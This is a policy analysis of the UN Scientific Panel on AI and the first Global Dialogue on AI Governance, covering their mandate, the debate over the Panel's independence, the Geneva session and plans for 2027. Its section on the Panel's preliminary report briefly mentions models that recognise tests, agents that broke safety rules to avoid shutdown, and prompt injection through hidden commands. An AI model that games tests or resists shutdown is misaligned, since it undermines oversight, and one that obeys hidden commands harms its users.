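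Paragraph 11 therefore encourages voluntary contributions from governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations, including travel support for participants from developing countries. Donors must accept publicity for their contributions, but AI companies may contribute. The Panel's first donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund financed by technology wealth.

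### Does the Dialogue end in 2027?

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at a policy forum in July 2026 said the Panel has a three-year remit, whereas the Dialogue "is currently mandated to convene only once more". The resolution does not support this description of the Dialogue. Paragraph 5 makes the Dialogue annual and sets no end date. Paragraph 6 names venues only for 2026 and 2027, but its word "initially" implies that more sessions will follow.

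Under paragraph 12, the General Assembly "may" consider and decide on the continuation of both bodies' terms of reference during the Compact review at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. No clause sets an expiry date, so the more natural reading is that the Panel and the Dialogue continue unless the Assembly acts, though the paragraph could also be read to mean that they lapse unless renewed. Under either reading, its members' three-year terms do not make the Panel more secure than the Dialogue, because the Assembly could end the Panel before those terms run out.

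The participants were right about the practical situation. The second session is due in New York in May 2027, some months before the review can begin, and a third session has no venue or budget.

### The launch and the American objection

The Dialogue formally began on 25 September 2025 with a meeting in New York during the General Assembly's high-level week, when heads of state and government gather. Under the resolution, this was an "informal meeting" chaired by the Assembly's president. Earlier drafts had called it a "side event". The first working session was more than nine months away, a gap that Mishra and Manger called "an eternity in AI timelines".

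The UN opened applications for the Panel on the same day. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries had applied by 31 October, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. *UN announces independent international scientific panel on AI approved by General Assembly*, Citizen Portal's machine-written summary of a UN press briefing, says that the ITU, ODET and UNESCO reviewed the candidates. If that is correct, the review gave the ITU some influence over the membership, although Guterres made the final choice.

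Guterres announced his 40 nominees for the Panel, two of them American, on 4 February 2026, and the Assembly appointed them on 12 February by 117 votes to 2. The United States had insisted on a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the US representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, although 72 of the 193 member states recorded no position.

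Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian member, alleging close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Britain voiced no objection to anyone on the list but urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

The members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs at their first meeting, on 3 March. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Ressa is a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate who has spent much of her career on disinformation.

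### The preliminary report

The Panel published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue met in Geneva. Ressa told reporters that the members had written it in about a month and a half. They called it preliminary. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a UN press release (United Nations, 2026).

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. One reason is that AI companies design most of the safety tests for their own models and mostly choose which results officials see. Another is that the tests are becoming less reliable, since some models have memorized the answers and some can recognize that they are being tested.

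The Panel is most worried about agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. By one measure, the length of the software tasks they can complete doubles every four to seven months. There is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and in laboratory tests some systems have broken safety rules to avoid being shut down. Outsiders can also hijack agents by hiding commands in the documents or code that the agents read. Against widely used coding agents, such attacks succeeded in up to 84% of attempts.

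Much of the report is about who controls AI. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Companies produced 91% of notable new models in 2025. 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. The Panel concludes that poorer countries need the capacity to shape and adapt AI, as well as access to it. One of the report's examples is a machine translation involving Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

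The findings on benefits and jobs are more cautious. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, but it worked because a care network already existed to treat them. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by about 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect. The Panel says research does not yet allow a clear conclusion about jobs.

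The members counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and found little evidence of how well they work. They list AI for Good among the places where governments, developers and scientists already talk, but describe all of these as "thematic, partial and ad hoc". They call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for a permanent dialogue. This comes close to a recommendation, and it favours the UN, which created the Panel.

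The co-chairs insisted they were making no recommendations. Bengio said recommendations would politicize the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. "The prescribing happens next week in Geneva", Ressa added, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the briefing. However, the Dialogue cannot prescribe anything either under the resolution.

### The argument over independence

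A week after the Panel's preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, published on the website Tech Policy Press, that readers could not tell how independent the Panel is. Virginia Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel. She and her colleagues noted that the report names the four donors but omits how much each gave and on what conditions, and that it contains no declarations of interest by individual members. They stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture. Other scientific bodies disclose more, however. The European Medicines Agency, for example, publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database.

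This is the critics' best point, and the resolution is partly responsible, because it requires members to disclose their interests but doesn't require anyone to publish them. The closest the UN has come to a reply is its FAQ, written before the criticism, which says that disclosure and service in a personal capacity help to keep the Panel impartial, but this doesn't help outsiders check for themselves.

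Tucker and colleagues were also unsure whether governments could filter the Panel's findings. According to the FAQ, the findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", and the resolution gives states no right to edit them. The support staff are a more realistic concern, because ODET, which has its own policies to promote, coordinates the Panel's secretariat, and two of the report's nine rapporteurs came from the ITU. The Panel says that the staff who helped with editing and drafting answered to its members on content.

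The critics also complained that the report smooths over disagreement. It presents a "broad consensus" and says that no member has to endorse every point, but does not say who disagreed about what. Ressa had described the process similarly, but as a strength. With 40 scientists, she told reporters, "you build toward the center", and the result was the minimum on which all of them agreed. This agreement makes the warnings harder to dismiss as the view of a few alarmed members. But governments cannot learn from the report which risks the experts still argue about, even though the Panel describes documenting disagreements as part of its mandate.

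Tucker and colleagues also objected that the Panel criticizes companies for testing themselves and then relies on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence". This is fair for some of the material but less so for the doubling times, which come from METR and Epoch AI, research groups that do not build frontier models. They also asked why catastrophic risks from frontier AI get more space than the everyday harms of existing systems. This is harder to answer, because the Panel does not explain how it ranked its subjects. On the same site, Salvaggio (2026) attacked the content in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, and McNeil (2026) did so by arguing that the UN's own vision entrenches the concentration of power that the Panel warns about.

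The Panel could adopt several of the proposed remedies itself by publishing its methods, the records of its deliberations and the points on which its members disagree. Britain had asked for something similar in February. Governments and the UN would have to decide whether to pool donations, so that no donor pays for a particular piece of work, and whether to separate the secretariat from ODET.

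## The first Global Dialogue in Geneva and the ITU's part in it

The Global Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026 at Palexpo, where the ITU's AI for Good summit began on the second day. The ITU ran much of the event, but the General Assembly had authority over it. The Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, had appointed Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, as co-chairs, and they set the topics. The ITU and UNESCO coordinated the joint secretariat, which also included the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) and the Secretary-General's executive office.

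### Who organized it and who paid

In April Bogdan-Martin forwarded Guterres's invitation to the ITU's member states with a covering letter, the ITU's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance at Palexpo, Geneva, Switzerland* (2026). She asked them to reply early and invited countries and organizations to contribute towards "defraying the cost of its organization", as the General Assembly had provided no new money for the Dialogue. The letter also described the week as "positioning Geneva as the central forum" for a shared approach to AI, although the Dialogue was due to move to New York the following year.

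The joint secretariat decided on late registration requests and chose which participants from developing countries would receive travel support. According to the United Nations, the ASEAN Foundation, Slovakia's foreign ministry and two German political foundations, Friedrich Ebert and Heinrich Böll, funded the travel. The UN does not list the amounts.

Switzerland's contribution is also hard to measure. In the automatic transcript of the opening, the UN's *Setting the Scene*, Tammsaar thanks the Swiss government "for hosting us" and Bogdan-Martin thanks it for "very generous support", but neither mentions a sum. Switzerland also co-organizes AI for Good and the WSIS Forum, so some of that support may have been for the whole week. It is unclear who paid for the hall or for interpretation into six languages.

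The ITU contributed to the content mainly through the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI. The General Assembly's review of WSIS in December 2025 had asked the group to map the UN's AI training and fellowships, look for gaps and report to the Dialogue. On the second afternoon, Lamanauskas and colleagues from UNESCO and the UN Development Programme launched an expanded online directory, the UN AI Resource Hub. The UN's transcript of the session, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, records that the group, by then five years old, had found 623 capacity-building initiatives, only 87 of which involved more than one UN body.

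### From 1,532 submissions to four clusters

Consultations began in January 2026, and by the end of April organizations and individuals had sent 1,532 written submissions. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, by Aneja and Gupta (2026) of Digital Futures Lab, reports that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent the largest share.

Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, according to the ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Most other groups put safety first. The two priorities overlap, because a government without trained staff and computing power cannot check whether a system is safe. When Ressa presented the Panel's report, she told ministers that most of their countries "cannot yet test these systems". More than 500 submissions included a request for the process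 to continue after July.

López and Tammsaar compressed the resolution's seven topics into four clusters:

- AI's opportunities and its social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- AI divides, including capacity-building and open-source AI
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including the compatibility of different approaches to governance
- human rights, together with transparency, accountability and human oversight

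One government and one non-governmental participant co-chaired each discussion. Aneja and Gupta infer the UN's priorities from the order of the discussions, which put opportunities and capacity ahead of safety and rights. The order is weak evidence of those priorities because some of the discussions ran in parallel.

### What governments said

Each country had three minutes to speak, and leaders and groups of countries had five. The organizers had set the microphones to switch off automatically.

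Guterres told the opening session that "we cannot vibe code the future of humanity", a reference to letting AI write software without looking closely at the result. He asked countries to agree on common methods for testing the most advanced systems, and he asked companies to sign an AI Child Safety Pledge. Companies that signed would have to test, under independent oversight, any system that children can access. They would also have to stop their systems from generating sexual images of children, and detect, report and remove such images. If a system detected a child in distress, it would have to connect the child to a person who could help.

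He also announced a network of centres for AI capacity-building, for which more than 20 countries had nominated institutions. He said he would soon send the General Assembly recommendations for a Global Fund for AI. Baerbock told reporters that the fund would be set up before the next Dialogue but could not say how large it would be, according to the transcript in the UN's *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Guterres wanted AI companies to disclose their environmental footprint and power every data centre with renewable energy by 2030. He also called for a ban on autonomous weapons, though he acknowledged that the Dialogue was about civilian AI.

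The United States had accused the UN in February of exceeding its mandate. Without naming the country, Baerbock told anyone with such doubts that "the answer is right here" in the UN Charter, which commits members to cooperate on economic and social problems.

The American government sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. Tanner and colleagues report that she emphasized adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Richardson (2026), who took part in the Dialogue, writes in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* for the G20 Interfaith Forum that Strickland wanted industry to be a full partner because companies often understand the scope of AI development better than governments. Neither account mentions her repeating the February objection. A month before Geneva, a State Department official opposed global AI standards but saw value in coordinating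 on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

Roberto Viola of the European Commission spoke for the EU. In his statement, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) as *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), he described an approach "grounded in international human rights law", warned of a race to the bottom in which countries pursue technology at any cost, and insisted that the Scientific Panel be free of outside pressure. According to the EEAS's *Consultation on the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the EU had asked at an earlier consultation for a mechanism to track whether countries kept the human rights commitments they made in Geneva. Governments made no joint commitments at the Geneva meeting.

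The Group of 77 and China calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue" in its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026). The bloc asks for permanent capacity-building programmes, funding for them, a Dialogue that leads to practical help, and better coordination within the UN. Uruguay's delegate, who delivered the statement, seems to have run out of time during the fourth request. Delegates in the hall apparently never heard the later passages of the written version, in which the bloc demands full respect for national sovereignty and calls human oversight, safeguards against discrimination and respect for international law "essential".

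### The split over human rights

The bloc's text does not mention human rights. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, finds the same omission in the statements of Japan, Türkiye and Zambia, which spoke for the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly referred to international human rights law. The post concludes that governments are divided over whether to base global AI governance on human rights.

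The division only roughly separates rich countries from poor ones. Japan is on one side, and Uruguay is on both because it left the phrase out when speaking for the bloc but used it when speaking for itself. Eswatini's prime minister and Qatar's technology minister, whose countries also belong to the bloc, both called for AI to respect human rights. The omission therefore reflects what 134 countries could agree on more than what each of them thinks. It could still matter in 2027, when the co-chairs have to look for common understandings among governments and the bloc is likely to negotiate from a joint position.

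China's industry minister called the UN the primary channel for AI governance, then invited delegates to a conference to be held in Shanghai ten days later. At that conference, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed.

### How many people came

Published attendance figures range from 2,200 to over 4,200. The best figure is in the Co-Chairs' summary, which gives a total of more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organizations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

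The higher figure probably counts registrations. Amandeep Singh Gill, who heads ODET, said at the opening that more than 4,000 people "have registered", and the EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* later reported over 4,200 participants. EJIL: Talk! also gives 4,200, citing the UN's FAQ, but the FAQ now gives "over 3,000". The lowest figure, 2,200 people from over 100 countries, comes from the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), which reports what the co-chairs said at a follow-up meeting but does not explain what the figure covers.

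### The four points and the ITU's ten

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas of "emerging convergence" that López and Tammsaar identified. The table shows them beside the closest matches among the ten points that Al Mesmar and Bouverot issued a year earlier at the ITU's AI Governance Dialogue.

| Co-Chairs' summary, 2026 | Closest match in the ITU's ten points, 2025 |
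|---|---|
| AI holds significant promise and has wide-ranging implications; countries must weigh opportunities against risks and build "capacity, not access alone" | Inclusion that "goes beyond access"; capacity-building |
| Divides in infrastructure, connectivity, computing power, data and skills persist; closing them takes investment, cooperation and access to technology | Capacity-building; access to computing power |
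| Human rights, and in particular the protection of children, must be considered throughout the AI life cycle | None |
| No government, company or institution can govern AI alone; approaches should be inclusive and interoperable, and the UN offers "a distinctive convening platform" | Participation by all stakeholders; interoperable policies |

Three of the four have a counterpart, but the shared wording is mostly common UN language. The General Assembly had already put capacity, human rights and compatible approaches on the Dialogue's agenda. The Scientific Panel contrasted access with capacity in its report, as did the Group of 77 and China in its statement, and both are closer sources for that contrast than the ITU's text.

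The differences are also evidence against ITU influence. If the ITU had steered the summary, technical standards would be the most likely topic to appear in it, along with the benchmarks and audits that the ten points recommend. None of these is among the four points, and neither is the supervision of large models. The ITU's text does not mention human rights or children. ITU staff in the secretariat could have suggested some of the wording, but the overlap does not require that explanation.

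The EU had wanted a summary that reflected both agreement and disagreement, according to Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue*. The four points include only areas of agreement. The third point leaves the dispute about human rights largely unresolved, because a government can accept that rights "must be considered" without accepting them as the legal basis for AI governance.

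### Critics and the organizers' replies

Five civil-society coalitions welcomed the Dialogue as a start but complained that women and Indigenous peoples had too small a part in it, and that governments had few chances to talk directly with other participants. Their joint assessment, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), asked for the summary to adopt a precautionary approach and to name uses of AI that governments should ban or suspend, such as mass biometric surveillance and harmful social scoring. The four points include neither request.

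The coalitions also wanted help with visas for people from developing countries, at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels and a clearer explanation of what the clusters' co-chairs were supposed to do. African participants had raised the visa problem in Geneva too, where, according to Richardson, some proposed "AI passports" for experts.

Aneja and Gupta go further and question the assumption that more access to AI is good for poorer countries. They argue that the UN rarely asks who profits when a country adopts AI, or whether the technology works in development projects. They also say the Dialogue discussed harms without clearly identifying the companies and governments responsible. They want the Dialogue to work towards mandatory disclosure and enforceable limits.

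The EJIL: Talk! article describes access as the Dialogue's most promising subject. It finds no shared basis in human rights or general principles of governance, but argues that governments could make real commitments on access to technology and the ability to set conditions on it. This is a better guide to what governments might agree on in New York, given how they ranked their priorities. Aneja and Gupta's objection is still a good reason to attach conditions, since a fund that pays for computing power could mainly benefit the companies that sell it.

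Participants at the policy forum that Tanner and colleagues summarized were more positive. Several called the outcome "glass-half-full", and more than one saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments in the global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. One said the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, as a conductor does an orchestra.

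The UN defends the absence of negotiations as "a deliberate design" that lets every country take part on an equal footing, and says the Dialogue is meant to build understanding over several sessions. When a reporter asked about concrete results, López pointed to the summary that would follow and to the Partnerships Hub, an online collection that eventually held more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives. These are voluntary, and many were under way before the Dialogue. Tammsaar said two days were not enough to do everything and that the General Assembly had set the limit.

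Baerbock argued that countries need not wait for all 193 UN members to agree. She gave the example of the chatbot Grok, which quickly lost a feature that undressed women in photographs after India objected. An objection can work when it comes from a market of India's size, but a company could more easily ignore one from Lesotho.

The organizers have not really answered the complaint about how they used people's contributions. The UN says the submissions helped shape the agenda, but this is hard to check. The Global Network Initiative reports that, at a meeting right after the Dialogue, working groups of civil-society, academic and industry participants found that UN processes were still not transparent about how such contributions affect the outcome.

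### The AI for Good Global Commission

The ITU launched its AI for Good Global Commission on 2 July, four days before the Dialogue opened. Tanner and colleagues put its membership at about 44. Its members include presidents, ministers, heads of UN agencies and executives such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It follows the model of the Broadband Commission, through which the ITU and UNESCO bring officials and executives together to promote internet access.

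Every UN member can attend the Dialogue and ask to speak, and other organizations can apply to take part. Most countries have no seat on the Commission. Companies have a stronger position there than at the Dialogue because their executives are members alongside heads of state, and Salesforce's Marc Benioff is co-chair. American industry is much better represented on the Commission than the American government was at the Dialogue.

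A small group of powerful people may get things done faster than 163 delegations, especially on the Commission's stated priority, the 2.2 billion people still offline. But it has a weaker claim to speak for those people, and some of its members sell the chips and cloud services that wider access to AI would require.

### Preparing for New York

The second Dialogue will take place on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed new co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, both UN ambassadors.

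The ITU is also due to give up its leading role in the secretariat. Gill announced at the opening in Geneva that his office, ODET, was preparing to take over coordination for 2027. The UN still lists the same four bodies in the joint secretariat, so the ITU and UNESCO remain members. According to Oweke, governments had been reluctant to give ODET the job. But the resolution does not specify which body should coordinate, and an office at UN headquarters is a natural choice for a session in New York.

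Williams and Cha were appointed less than seven months before the session. Their task is harder than that of their predecessors, who only had to describe what they heard. The civil-society coalitions urged them to consult on the agenda at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting open to all stakeholders. They will also work with a new Secretary-General, because Guterres leaves office at the end of December.
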